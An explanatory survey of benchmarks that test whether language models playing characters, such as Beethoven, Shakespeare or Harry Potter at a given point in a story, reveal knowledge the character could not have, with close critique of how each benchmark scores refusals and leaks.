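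Known errors are hard to catch because they closely resemble true memories. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B's activations at the end of each question and found that those for true memories and known errors largely overlapped. In one example, a user asks Beethoven whether he remembers Karl Amenda, whom the user describes as a dear friend who taught him the violin and viola. Amenda was a friend, but Beethoven's teacher was a relative, Franz Rovantini. Llama's Beethoven remembered Amenda as a "most excellent and patient instructor".

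Different kinds of help also work for the two kinds of error. With passages from Wikipedia in the prompt, GPT-3.5 caught 47% of known errors, up from 24%, but only 28% of unknown ones, up from 25%. With four sample questions and good answers instead, it caught 61% of unknown errors but only 26% of known ones. To correct a known error, such as a wrong date, the model needs the right information. For an unknown error, it mostly needs an example of how a puzzled character replies, because it already has the relevant facts, such as that Newton never went to Tsinghua.

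The scoring of unknown errors is strict. One question asks Martin Luther King whether he was the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. Llama, playing King, said he was not, repeated the description of van Rossum and correctly named King's father. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because King should not have recognised the name or the language. But all the information about van Rossum in the answer came from the question, and a person can deny being a stranger's son without knowing who the stranger is. Another answer is a clearer failure. Asked whether Newton shares the credit for calculus with Marie Curie, GPT-3.5, playing Newton, said he did not but praised her contributions to physics and chemistry, which the question had not mentioned.

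A more serious problem is that all 990 questions contain a mistake, so a chatbot that objected to every question could score well. The researchers' own method has the model recall related facts, look them up and then write down its doubts about the question before answering. GPT-3.5 caught 74% of known errors and 86% of unknown ones this way. To find out whether the model had become more accurate or just more likely to object, the researchers would also need to ask questions without mistakes, such as the one about Newton's degree with the correct date.

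## Questions from another era or another fictional world

A model must have learned the correct date to spot a wrong one in a question about Newton. Questions from far outside a character's world should be easier, because they require only a rough idea of who the character is. For example, the fact that Beethoven died in 1827 is enough to work out that he never programmed a computer.

Shao and colleagues, who coined the term "character hallucination", asked several models playing Beethoven how to write a Python program for quicksort, a standard method of putting a list in order. Alpaca, a small model given a description of Beethoven, explained the code. So did a model that the researchers had trained on scenes from his life. In a version also trained on a few dozen scenes of people pestering him about things he couldn't know, Beethoven replied that he didn't understand and asked for an explanation.

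ChatGPT's reply is harder to classify. Playing Beethoven, it said it wasn't familiar with "this 'Python' you speak of", but then compared arranging notes with arranging the elements in "a sorting algorithm", showing some of the knowledge it had denied. The judge model, GPT-3.5, rated hallucination on a single seven-point scale, which can't show that a reply both denied knowledge and displayed it.

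### Four kinds of question for Gandalf

Liu and colleagues built RoleRef, a benchmark of about 45,000 questions for characters from novels. Roughly a quarter are ordinary questions that the character should answer. The rest are four kinds of question that it should refuse or correct. To create the questions from another story, the researchers took ordinary questions written for a character in one series and put them to a character in another. The table gives their examples for Gandalf and three models' scores out of 2.

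| Kind of question | Example for Gandalf | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 1.98 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| From another story | Why is Aunt Petunia dyeing Dudley's old clothes for Harry? | 1.99 | 1.82 | 1.97 |
| Contradicts the character's description | How can I become as omnipotent as you? | 1.81 | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| Contains a false fact about the story | How did you use invisibility spells to evade the Black Riders? | 1.49 | 1.44 | 1.08 |
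| About an event the character missed | Were you there when Goldberry said goodbye to Frodo? | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.88 |

GPT-4o handled questions from another story almost perfectly but did much worse on questions about events the character had missed, where it was no better than GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the description in the prompt is enough to spot the problem. It shows that Gandalf doesn't belong in Privet Drive and isn't omnipotent, but the model has to remember the plot to know that he was absent when Goldberry said goodbye. Classifiers trained on the models' activations also had more trouble telling questions about missed events from ordinary ones.

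Each score is the average of a judge model's ratings on nine criteria. The judge, GPT-4o, rated each reply from 0 to 2 on each criterion. Only two of the criteria concern refusing the question or noticing its mistake. The others include style, personality and relevance. A reply that failed those two completely and was perfect on the other seven would score 14 ÷ 9 = 1.56, which is more than GPT-4o's average for missed events, so we can't infer from that average how often GPT-4o refused. The ranking of the four kinds still seems sound, since three other judge models and five human readers of the novels ranked them in the same order when they rated Llama 3 8B.

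### Saying no, then answering

A model may answer a question its character shouldn't, either because it fails to detect the problem or because it detects the problem and answers anyway. *CHARM*, the benchmark that has Shakespeare answer questions about the chess prodigy Beth Harmon, measures these two failures separately. Its 40 characters come from five regions: the English-speaking countries (Britain and the United States), Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Each region has four real and four fictional characters.

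The questions are put to the 20 characters that the benchmark classes as historical, such as Confucius, Queen Victoria and Don Quixote. Some questions are about 30 modern things, such as smartphones. Others are about the four contemporary people or characters from the same region, so Queen Victoria is asked about Steve Jobs and Beth Harmon. Two native reviewers from each region checked every item.

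In the awareness test, the model has to say yes or no to a question such as "Do you know Beth Harmon?" The right answer is always no. In the compliance test, it faces a factual question with five options, one of which is "I cannot answer that question". Abstaining is always right. The model takes the tests in separate conversations, so it can't see its earlier answers. Pairing the results gives four outcomes:

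| | Shakespeare abstains when asked who taught Beth Harmon chess | Shakespeare picks a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| **He has said he doesn't know her** | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| **He has said he knows her** | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

The next table shows how often each model recognised the boundary in the awareness test and abstained in the compliance test. The last two columns give the compliance gap as a share of all compliance questions of each type.

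| Model | Recognised | Abstained | Gap: modern things | Gap: people and characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 18.2% | 30.1% |

In all six models, compliance gaps were more common than recognition failures. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 50.3% and 4.5%, respectively. The researchers conclude that models mostly fail to act on boundaries they can recognise.

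GPT-5.5's performance varied widely by type of question, which the overall figures don't show. Its results imply that it abstained on at least 85% of the questions about modern things but at most 12% of those about people and characters. The first two columns also contain different mixes of questions, with modern things making up 88% of the awareness questions but only 45% of the compliance questions. A model that does poorly on people and characters therefore loses much more in the second column than in the first.

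The researchers suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. They label the questions about people and characters "cross-universe", but that doesn't explain why these questions are harder, because Queen Victoria and Steve Jobs, for example, lived in the same universe, a century apart. The wording of the questions might explain it. One question about modern concepts, what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies, has no factual answer for the model to retrieve. A question about a character, such as "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?", looks like a quiz question, which models have had a lot of practice answering.

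Some of the official answers are doubtful too. The benchmark's historical characters are supposed to date from before 1900, but they include the film boxer Rocky Balboa, and a chatbot playing him loses marks for having heard of smartphones or Steve Jobs. Because the right answer is always "no" or an abstention, a chatbot that denied knowing anything would get full marks on both tests.

### Does the model know the answer?

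To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers count a case as a verified override, meaning that the model's own knowledge has overridden the character's ignorance, only if it meets three conditions. The model, as Shakespeare, says that he doesn't know Beth Harmon. It then picks the true answer about her. Finally, when it plays Beth Harmon herself, it gives the same true answer. The override rate is

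Override rate = cases that meet all three conditions ÷ cases that meet the first two

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 100% (388 of 388 cases) and GPT-5.5 scored 98.3% (510 of 519). GPT-4o scored 78.3%, but on only 60 cases. The researchers also asked the models the same questions without giving them a role. GPT-4o answered 93.3% of the 60 correctly, which confirms that it knew most of the facts.

GPT-4o had about 571 compliance gaps on questions about people and characters, and it picked a false answer in roughly 510 of them. It chose the true answer in about 11% of the gaps, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options other than abstention. Perhaps GPT-4o was avoiding the truth and offering the sort of wrong guess that Shakespeare might make. That would still be a failure under the benchmark's rules, but it wouldn't be a leak. Verified overrides account for about 8%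 of GPT-4o's gaps of this type and 79% of GPT-5.5's, so models with the same compliance score can behave quite differently.

The awareness answers also poorly predict whether a model will abstain on later questions. The published counts imply that GPT-5.5 abstained on none of the 643 questions about people it had labeled unknown to the character. GPT-4o abstained on 17 of 588 such questions, or 3%, compared with 59 of 144, or 41%, when it had labeled the person known. This reversal may be an accident of a few pairs of characters, since the test has only 80 yes-or-no questions about people, each matched with about nine factual questions. But it doesn't support the idea that a model uses a stable representation of what Shakespeare knows when it answers.

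### Differences between regions

Averaged over the six models, the compliance gap was largest for Spanish characters (56.0%), followed by English-speaking (48.6%), Chinese (45.7%), Indonesian (37.9%) and Korean ones (36.5%). These figures come from *CHARM*'s appendix; the main text gives averages about two or three points higher, in the same order. *CHARM* attributes the pattern to models having more knowledge of well-documented Western characters, and so more to suppress.

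Not all the models fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 had a larger gap for Korean characters (50.4%) than for English-speaking ones (38.9%), as did Qwen3 8B (30.7% and 19.7%). Only four characters in each region receive questions, and results differ far more between models than between regions. The researchers treat the pattern as a broad tendency.

### Why GPT-4o passes one test and fails the other

GPT-4o's results on RoleRef and CHARM are hard to reconcile. It scored 1.99 out of 2 on RoleRef's questions from another story, but abstained on only 18.9% of CHARM's compliance questions. On the compliance questions about people and characters, which are the closest match to RoleRef's, it abstained on only 10.4%.

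The scoring can't explain this. GPT-4o's average of 1.99 out of 2 on RoleRef leaves hardly any room for a hidden weakness in refusing. It lost only about 0.09 points in total across the nine criteria, so even if the whole loss fell on the refusal criterion, its score there would still be about 1.9. GPT-4o was judging its own replies, but human raters gave the much smaller Llama 3 8B 1.94 on the same kind of question, so bias from self-grading isn't the only reason for high scores.

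The prompts are a more promising explanation. Liu and colleagues say their prompting method tells the model to refuse questions beyond the role's knowledge. CHARM's compliance prompt contains no instruction to refuse. It tells the model twice to select "the correct answer", but also to choose whatever the character would most likely say. For Shakespeare and Beth Harmon, these two instructions require different answers.

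The answer format also differs. In RoleRef, Gandalf can say in his own words that he has never heard of Aunt Petunia. In CHARM, Shakespeare has to choose between four ready-made answers and "I cannot answer that question", which doesn't quite sound like him. RoleRef also gives each character a profile based on Wikipedia, while CHARM describes Shakespeare only as "a renowned English playwright and poet".

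In a CHARM experiment, GPT-4o was asked the awareness question first and the factual question second in the same conversation. Abstention on questions about people and characters rose from 10.4% to 80.6%, with the same five options, so multiple choice alone does not stop GPT-4o from abstaining. CHARM cautions that the model, having just said no, may only be staying consistent with that answer. Neither study put the same questions to GPT-4o in both formats, or with both a short and a long description, so the effect of those differences is unknown. There is better evidence about the prompt, but it comes from other models.

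### Asking the dead about the living

In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, including Marie Curie, Elvis Presley and Marilyn Monroe. They asked each character questions such as who the 41st US president was and who was president in a given year. They instructed the models to play the role and output only the answer. Without a role, the models answered every question correctly.

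The researchers expected characters to answer questions about their own lifetime and abstain from later ones. They used three measures:

- The abstention rate is the share of replies in which the character refuses or says it lacks the knowledge.
- The answer rate is the share in which it names a president.
- Conditional accuracy is the share of correct answers among replies that did not abstain.

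The first two don't have to add up to 100%, because a character can both abstain and answer, as ChatGPT's Beethoven did with Python. When Llama 3.1 8B abstained on a question about a time after the character's death, it went on to answer about 60% of the time. Its Marie Curie said she didn't know who the 46th president was and would ask her husband, then reported, "Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

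The models rarely abstained in any case. The table shows how often they abstained from questions about times after the character's death, before and after Bai and colleagues made the prompt stricter. The stricter prompt included the year of death and an instruction to compare it with the year of the event before answering.

| Model | Abstained, simple prompt | Change in abstention, strict prompt | Change in accuracy, strict prompt |
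|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | +75.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | +88.4 points | −7.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | under 3% | +66.1 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 nano | under 3% | +87.4 points | −13.7 points |

These models are well out of date, but changing only the prompt moved two models from almost never abstaining to abstaining most of the time. GPT-4o's results on RoleRef and CHARM differ by about as much, so the prompt is the most likely explanation for most of the conflict. This is still uncertain, because the strict prompt added both a fact and an instruction, and RoleRef's prompt may have differed from it in both wording and force.

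The simple prompt "You are Marilyn Monroe" also omits when the conversation takes place, which the model needs, and a user might reasonably want a Monroe who can discuss current politics. Bai and colleagues accept this as a legitimate way to play the part. Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano nearly always answered, which is consistent with this reading. Llama's and Claude's responses are harder to defend on these grounds because both models abstained only some of the time.

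If a model followed the rule that characters can't know about events after their death, its abstention rate should jump at the year of death. To apply the rule, it has to identify the year of the event and the year of death, then compare them. Bai and colleagues asked about each of the 30 years before and after a character's death. Claude's abstention rate rose gradually after the death, and Llama's rose even less. Part of the problem was that Llama sometimes got the year of death wrong. When asked for it directly, Llama was right 91% of the time with no role and 84% of the time in character. In character, it also sometimes misstated whether the character was dead.

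Playing a role also made the models less accurate on the questions they did answer. Conditional accuracy on questions about the presidents fell from 100% to about 92% for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano, and fell slightly for Claude. It also fell when the models played living celebrities such as Taylor Swift, so the character's death was not the cause. On yes-or-no questions about the year a work of art came out, Llama's accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 38.6%.

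Bai and colleagues think that playing a role shifts the model's internal representation of time. They trained a simple program to predict years from Llama's activations, and its typical error on questions about presidents grew from 2.6 years with no role to 10.8 years in a role. The order of events stayed almost the same. They argue that the strict prompt reduces accuracy more because it deepens the model's immersion in the role. Another possible explanation is that the strict prompt required the model to compare two dates while still telling it to output only the answer, which left no room to work through the comparison. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

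### Questions beyond a character's abilities

Dates of death give a clear test because someone who died in 1962 can't know about events in 1990. It is harder to say what an invented character doesn't know. For *RoleMRC*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write profiles of 10,200 invented people, each with a section on the limits of their abilities and knowledge. An embedding model then searched a large collection of reading-comprehension questions for those most and least related to each profile. The researchers treated the most related question as within the character's knowledge and the least related as beyond it.

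For Evan Brightcode, a web developer, the most related question was what a full-stack developer is, and the least related was which foods raise the number of platelets in the blood. It makes sense for Evan not to know about platelets. But for Jessica Thompson, who owns a local business, the least related question was how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, which she may well have learned at school. People can know about topics unrelated to their jobs. According to Evan's profile, he knows little about databases and servers. A question about those would better test whether the model was using his profile, but the search would be unlikely to choose one because databases are too closely related to his work.

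In the dataset's examples, a character asked about something beyond its knowledge either refuses or admits that the subject is outside its expertise and then tries to answer. In some two-turn examples, the user responds to a refusal by declaring that the character now knows everything, and the character should then try to answer. CHARM is less flexible and treats any answer to such a question as wrong. A reply such as Marie Curie's, which disclaims knowledge and then gives the answer, can therefore be wrong in one benchmark and a good example in another.

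To test whether a model stays within its character's knowledge, Lu and colleagues mixed questions the character should answer with ones it should refuse, so a model could not succeed by refusing everything. GPT-4 Turbo judged each reply right or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, after training on the dataset, scored 74.7%. Some of its errors may come from using knowledge the character shouldn't have, but the judge could also have marked it wrong for letting Jessica convert a temperature.

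## Questions about later events and scenes the character missed

A question about a later part of a character's own story may contain nothing foreign to the character's world, unlike a question to Shakespeare about Python or Steve Jobs. Suppose a user asks a chatbot playing Harry Potter in his first year how it felt to fly to school in an enchanted car with Ron. Harry knows Ron and the school, but he won't make the trip until the start of his second year. To avoid answering as if he remembers it, the model has to work out when the trip happens and compare that with where Harry is in the story. If the question is about a scene he missed, the model also has to work out who was there.

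Ahn and colleagues tested how the time until an event affects whether a model playing a character reveals knowledge of it. They wrote a small set of 15 questions about events late in the seventh Harry Potter book, eight for Harry and seven for Hermione, and asked each character its questions at the start of each school year. GPT-4 Turbo answered all 15 without showing knowledge of the future when the events were four to six years away, 14 when they were one to three years away, and only 7 at the start of the seventh year, when they were months away. GPT-3.5 fell from 7 to 1.

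### From scenes to questions

The main benchmark, TimeChara, contains 10,895 questions for 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Ahn and colleagues chose these series partly because language models know them well. Each character appears at 12 to 25 moments in the story, such as Hermione at Christmas in her first year or Frodo at Bilbo's farewell party.

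GPT-4 summarised each scene in one sentence and listed the characters who were present. The researchers discarded summaries that were vague or could describe more than one event, leaving 1,643. They then put the summaries into 18 templates, such as "Tell me your feelings when…" and "Did you see the moment when…". GPT-4 also wrote freer questions beginning with words like "who" and "why". To make false-premise questions, it first changed a detail of the summary, such as a person, an object or a place.

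The researchers knew the book and chapter of each event and of each character's point in the story, so they could sort the questions into types automatically. The table shows a question of each type about the enchanted car, which Harry and Ron take because they can't get through the barrier at King's Cross.

| Type | Character and moment | Question | Right kind of reply | Number in TimeChara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
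| Future | Harry, end of first year | How did you feel when Harry and Ron took the car? | He doesn't know what the user means | 2,923 |
| Past-absence | Hermione, Halloween of second year | The same | She wasn't there | 1,886 |
| Past-presence | Ron, Halloween of second year | The same | He was there, and describes it | 3,459 |
| Past-only | Harry, end of second year | Why did Harry and Ron use the car? | They couldn't get through the barrier | 1,379 |
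| Past-only, false premise | Harry, end of second year | Why did Harry and Ron consider swimming to Hogwarts? | They didn't; they flew | 1,248 |

The past-absence questions test whether a character knows where it was more than whether it knows too much. Hermione is allowed to know about the flight, since she might have heard about it afterwards, and fails only if she claims to have been there or gets the event wrong. She would pass if she accurately described the view from the car as something Ron had told her, even if he never told her.

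### What the characters gave away

For the main results, Ahn and colleagues sampled 600 questions: 200 about the future, 100 about missed scenes, 100 about scenes the character attended and 200 about other past facts, half of them with false premises. The prompt named the character and the moment, and told the model not to mention anything from later in the story. It also warned that a character who was absent from an event was unlikely to know about it. A judge model then marked each reply right or wrong. These are the scores from 2024:

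| Model | Future | Missed scenes | Attended scenes | Other past facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 59.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.0% | 33.0% | 91.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5% | 53.0% | 63.0% | 38.0% | 46.8% |

GPT-4o failed more than half of the questions about the future, despite the explicit instruction. A strict prompt worked much better in the experiments by Bai and colleagues, but it included the character's year of death and an instruction to compare dates. With a novel, the model has to infer when an event happens.

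GPT-4 Turbo can often tell when an event happens in a story. In a separate test without role-play, it had to identify the book and chapter of each event, and it correctly placed 83.5% of the future events after the character's point in the story. When playing the character, it passed on only 46.5% of the same questions, so on at least 37% of them it could place the event but still gave a wrong reply. The separate test let the model reason before answering, which doesn't explain the gap, because asking it to think step by step in character raised its score by only two points. As with Shakespeare and Beth Harmon, the model evidently had much of the information it needed and did not use it.

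Mistral 7B shows the opposite pattern. It placed only 30.5% of future events correctly but passed 44.5% of the questions, so some of its success must have another explanation. It may have learned too little about the later books to reveal their events. That would also fit its poor results on scenes the character had attended.

When a chatbot fails a question about its character's future, it may be relying on the question itself rather than on knowledge in the model's weights. For example, "Tell me your feelings when Harry and Ron took the enchanted car to Hogwarts" already describes the event, so a first-year Harry who says it was terrifying may just be playing along. That is still a mistake, but it is closer to accepting a false premise than to revealing the plot. If he adds that they crashed into a tree, that detail must have come from somewhere other than the question.

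The models also often missed actual false premises. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 74% of the ordinary questions about past facts, but only 44% of those with a false premise. In many of its mistakes, it didn't notice that the question had swapped one person or thing for another. Its scores on the false-premise questions ranged from 5 out of 25 for *Twilight* and 6 for *Harry Potter* to 17 for *The Lord of the Rings*.

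The averages in the last column of the table need careful interpretation, because a chatbot that denied all knowledge of every event would score better than GPT-3.5 or Mistral. It would pass the questions about the future and probably those about missed scenes. These two types make up half the sample, so its average would be about 50%.

### Searching the whole book

Letting a model search the books improves its answers about past events but makes it worse at withholding what happens later. When Ahn and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo up to six relevant passages for each question, its score on other past facts rose from 59% to 72%, but its score on future events fell from 46.5% to 33.5%. *Living the Novel* (2025), which describes a system for talking to characters from novels, calls an ordinary search index of a book "temporally flat". The index finds passages that resemble the question, whether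 they come from before or after the character's point in the story. For a question about the future, the best match is usually the scene the character must not know about.

When the researchers limited the search to earlier passages, the score on future events was 50%, hardly better than with no search. The limit kept later chapters out of the prompt, but the model's weights still contained information from them.

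### Signs of the same fault in 2026

These four models are old, and later researchers have tended to use other tests. In *DREAM*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same leakage problem but evaluate their system on three other benchmarks, including one of their own. *ArcANE* reuses TimeChara's prompt setup but not its questions. TimeChara's scores are therefore weak evidence of how often current models make these mistakes.

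Models still make these mistakes. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tests models that narrate interactive versions of films, using a list of what the narrator must not reveal before a certain point. In *Halloween*, the narrator had Laurie call out to Michael by name before he had escaped from the sanatorium. In *Toy Story*, the narrator wrote that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear" when Woody had not yet heard of him. Even though the sentence correctly says that Buzz is absent, it leaks his name.

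A similar problem occurs when models are not playing a character. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) reports that in conversations about a past period, the most common error was to give an answer that is true today. For instance, a model discussing a government of 2010 might name the present finance minister. To stay within a character's knowledge, a model therefore has to avoid an error that it may also make outside role-play.

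### What Dr Seward could know

Tang and colleagues built KBF-QA (KBF stands for "knowledge boundary fidelity"), the multiple-choice benchmark on which searching the book increased correct answers but nearly eliminated correct refusals. Its eight books include *Dracula*, *Treasure Island* and, in Chinese, *Solaris*. Of the 4,386 questions, 2,442 are about facts the character could know at that point in the story, and the other 1,944 are about facts the character could not know.

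A character can know a fact in four ways. It may have taken part in the event or watched it happen. It may belong to a group in which the fact is public, as the members of the Reform Club in *Around the World in Eighty Days* can see Phileas Fogg's photograph on the wall. Or the fact may be common knowledge in the story's world, such as that summer evenings are long. TimeChara sorts questions mainly by dates and lists of who was present, so it has no category for facts that are public only within a group.

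Two questions for Dr Seward, the asylum doctor in *Dracula*, show the difference between the groups. One is where his patient went when he slipped away one night. Seward followed him to a deserted house, so he should choose that answer. The other is whom his dear friend imitated in private before her illness got worse. Lucy wrote in her diary that she meant to imitate Mina, but at this point there is no sign that Seward has learned of it, so he should choose "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge". The characters share their diaries later in the novel, so the right answer to such a question can change.

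A language model drafted the questions, and the researchers checked them against the books and discarded those where it was unclear what the character knew. This makes the answers more reliable but removes some of the hardest cases, such as questions about rumours or things a character might have guessed. No independent readers have yet repeated the checks.

### Scoring recall and refusal together

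To combine the two halves of the test, Tang and colleagues use a harmonic mean, weighted by the number of questions. If n₁ questions test recall and n₂ test refusal, the score is

KBF = (n₁ + n₂) ÷ (n₁ ÷ recall + n₂ ÷ refusal)

where recall and refusal are the shares the model gets right in each group. If either share is zero, so is the score. With plain retrieval, the ordinary search of the whole book, recall was 63.8% and refusal was 10.0%:

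KBF = 4,386 ÷ (2,442 ÷ 0.638 + 1,944 ÷ 0.100) = 4,386 ÷ (3,828 + 19,440) = 0.189, or 18.9%

Dividing by a small number gives a large one, so the weak refusal score dominates the sum and pulls the result down. The next table compares this result with the share of all questions answered correctly, which we calculated from the published results. All the tested systems ran on GPT-5 mini. The last row is an imaginary chatbot that refuses every question.

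| System | Recall | Refusal | All questions | KBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Plain retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 18.9% |
| RAPTOR (retrieval with summaries) | 66.4% | 8.7% | 40.8% | 16.8% |
| HippoRAG (retrieval with a graph of facts) | 65.4% | 11.3% | 41.4% | 20.9% |
| ComoRAG (repeated retrieval for long stories) | 33.0% | 45.9% | 38.7% | 37.7% |
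| BookWorld (character agents built from novels) | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.9% | 38.7% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 0% |

Adding retrieval looks like a small improvement by the plain share, which rises from 37.2% to 40.0%, but the KBF score falls by half because the character has almost stopped admitting ignorance. The imaginary chatbot shows even more clearly how the plain share can mislead, since it would score higher than every real system in the table without answering a single question.

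Tang and colleagues' own system, ReverieMem, scores 73.3% on KBF, and no other real system reaches 40%. Choosing at random among the five options would score 20%, above plain retrieval and RAPTOR and just below HippoRAG's 20.9%. A larger model than GPT-5 mini would probably recall more of these famous books. Whether it would also refuse more often is less certain, since GPT-4 Turbo revealed the plot of Harry Potter despite its knowledge of the books.

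Two systems with opposite weaknesses can have the same KBF, so the two shares still have to appear beside it. The refusal share also combines questions about later events with questions about missed scenes, which TimeChara found to differ greatly in difficulty.

### In character at the right time

A character's behaviour can also reveal later parts of the story. Suppose a former bully asks Harry for help ten years after they last met. According to *ArcANE*, Harry would refuse early in the series, when he believes that people who do wrong should be punished. He would hesitate in the middle and agree later, when he has become more forgiving. A first-year Harry who forgives the bully at once is acting as he would several books later, but neither TimeChara nor KBF-QA could detect this error because he mentions no future event.

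The benchmark tests for this by repeating each question at every stage of a character's development. Language models first drew up "arcs" from each novel. Each arc follows one change in a character's values, motives or relationships and divides it into phases. The models then wrote questions with a different reference answer for each phase. The full set covers 87 characters from 19 novels, with 570 arcs and 4,854 questions. For the main evaluation, human readers checked the arcs from five of the books and accepted 205 out of 223.

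Each question is about a scene from the novel, a new situation in its world, or a situation outside that world, like the one with the bully. A judge model gives four scores from 1 to 100. The first measures whether the character acts as the reference answer says, the second whether it has the same reasons, and the third whether the reasons in the reference answer would lead to the action the model chose. For the fourth, the judge sees the answers from all the phases together and rates whether they change in the right direction and at the right points. A Harry who always forgives the bully could do well on the first three scores in the last phase, but the fourth would show that he never changes.

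Telling a model where the character was in the story did not ensure the right behaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.4 overall when its prompt contained only the character's identity and the current chapter, and 52.1 with a prompt in TimeChara's format. It scored 57.2 with summaries of the last five chapters and 62.4 with the arc up to the current phase. The arc gave the best result for all six models tested. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the arc beat the best alternative by only 0.5 points on scenes from the novel, where a search can find the relevant passage, but by 7.7 points on situations outside the novel's world.

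On two of three models, a hint containing only the name of the change and the current phase did nearly as well as the full arc, though it was about a fortieth of the length. An arc belonging to another character from the same novel did not help those two models in the same way, so the content matters, not just the format. With Qwen3-32B, the other character's arc was no better than having no arc at all.

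The size of the gain calls for caution because the same process produced the arcs and the reference answers. A model that receives the arc therefore also receives the benchmark's own interpretation of the character. Another reader might think that Harry forgives people sooner, or never quite does. *ArcANE* acknowledges that its reading is not the only defensible one. Annotators who checked the judge found 87% of its verdicts plausible, which supports the marking but doesn't establish which reading of Harry is right.

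Even so, the results suggest that a character can change and still be consistent. A score that compares every reply with a single description would have to mark either Harry's refusal or his forgiveness as inconsistent, though each is faithful to the books at the right time. It could also accept a reply that no longer fits the character, such as when the model tested by Gao and colleagues had a reformed Scrooge punish his clerk. Some traits should stay the same. When Don Quixote repents, he keeps his chivalrous manner but softens his knightly pose and turns towards his family.

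Training can improve how a model plays a character in each phase without improving how it portrays the character's change across phases. *ArcANE* used reinforcement learning to reward a 32-billion-parameter model for matching the reference answer in one phase at a time. Scores for individual phases rose by about nine points with all three judge models. But for the change across phases, one judge's score rose by 5.7 points and the other two fell by 5.0 and 5.8.

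Both TimeChara and *ArcANE* use chapter numbers to order events, which works for stories told mostly in order. If a novel opens with an old man and then returns to his childhood, a limit based on chapters would let a chatbot playing the boy remember being old. Gao and colleagues avoid this by looking for flashbacks and, where the text supports it, moving those scenes to their place in the character's life.

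## Secrets the model can read but the character cannot

In most of the tests on novels, the facts a character had to leave out were in the model's weights. In a game or simulation, they can also be in the prompt. The software keeps a record of each scene, including who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. It sends this record to a language model, which writes one character's lines at a time. If two mechanics mention in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, the model understands them even when its character knows no Spanish. A detective game, or a simulation of how rumours spread, works only if that character remains unaware of the mirror.

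People find it hard to set aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less, which psychologists call the "curse of knowledge." In October 2026, Zhang tested role-playing models for the same fault. The characters answered freely instead of choosing from a list, as they do in *CHARM*. The record also stated what each character could perceive, so the model didn't have to remember a plot or compare dates.

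### Twin scenes

A character who can't hear a conversation may still guess what it was about, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the hidden fact leaked. Zhang therefore wrote each of the study's 480 scenes in two versions that differ only in that fact. In one scene, Mira Sen is present but can't hear Alex say that the glove is in the church (version A) or that the broom is in the stairwell (version B). A companion then asks Mira what she found out about the item and its location.

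A program checks whether the reply names the object or the place from its own version, and whether it names either one from the other version. The score, in percentage points, is

Net use = share of replies naming their own scene's fact − share of replies naming the twin's fact

The table shows how this works for three ways of playing Mira.

| Mira's replies | Version A (glove, church) | Version B (broom, stairwell) | Net use |
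|---|---|---|---|
| "Try the church", both times | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| "I didn't catch it", both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The glove is in the church; the broom is in the stairwell | +1 | +1 | 100 |

Always guessing the church gives the right answer in version A but the other version's fact in version B, so the guesses cancel out. Only replies that change with the hidden fact raise the score. Qwen3.5-9B gave the third pair of replies. Playing Mira, it claimed to have heard Alex mention the glove, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly". When asked outside the role whether Mira had heard Alex, it correctly answered no for both versions.

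A character who never reveals anything would also have a net use of zero. Zhang therefore ran the same scenes with the speech marked as audible or understandable and counted how often the character passed it on, which is called "permitted use". A good model has low net use and high permitted use.

The program recognises only 12 objects and 12 places, with their synonyms, but its results matched human readers' judgments on 773 of 782 replies. When noise replaced the speech, only 0.3% of replies named the right object or place, so correct guesses were rare.

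### Foreign and unheard speech

The first experiment used three characters from a role-playing game and 11 open-weight models. The hidden speech was either in a language the character didn't know (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or in English but marked as inaudible. Net use was 66.7 points for the foreign speech and 72.2 points for the unheard speech, and every model scored above 45 on both. Gemma-4-31B's character described one conversation it couldn't hear as "some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer".

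Net use varied with the companion's question. It was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the foreign speakers had said, but still 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught the conversation, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next.

The way the prompt expressed the character's limits mattered too. Three of the figures below follow from differences that Zhang reports.

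| What the prompt contains | Net use |
|---|---|
| A list of the character's languages, without the one spoken | 66.7 |
| A label on the speech: not understood | 45.1 |
| The list, plus a sentence that the character doesn't speak the language | 34.0 |
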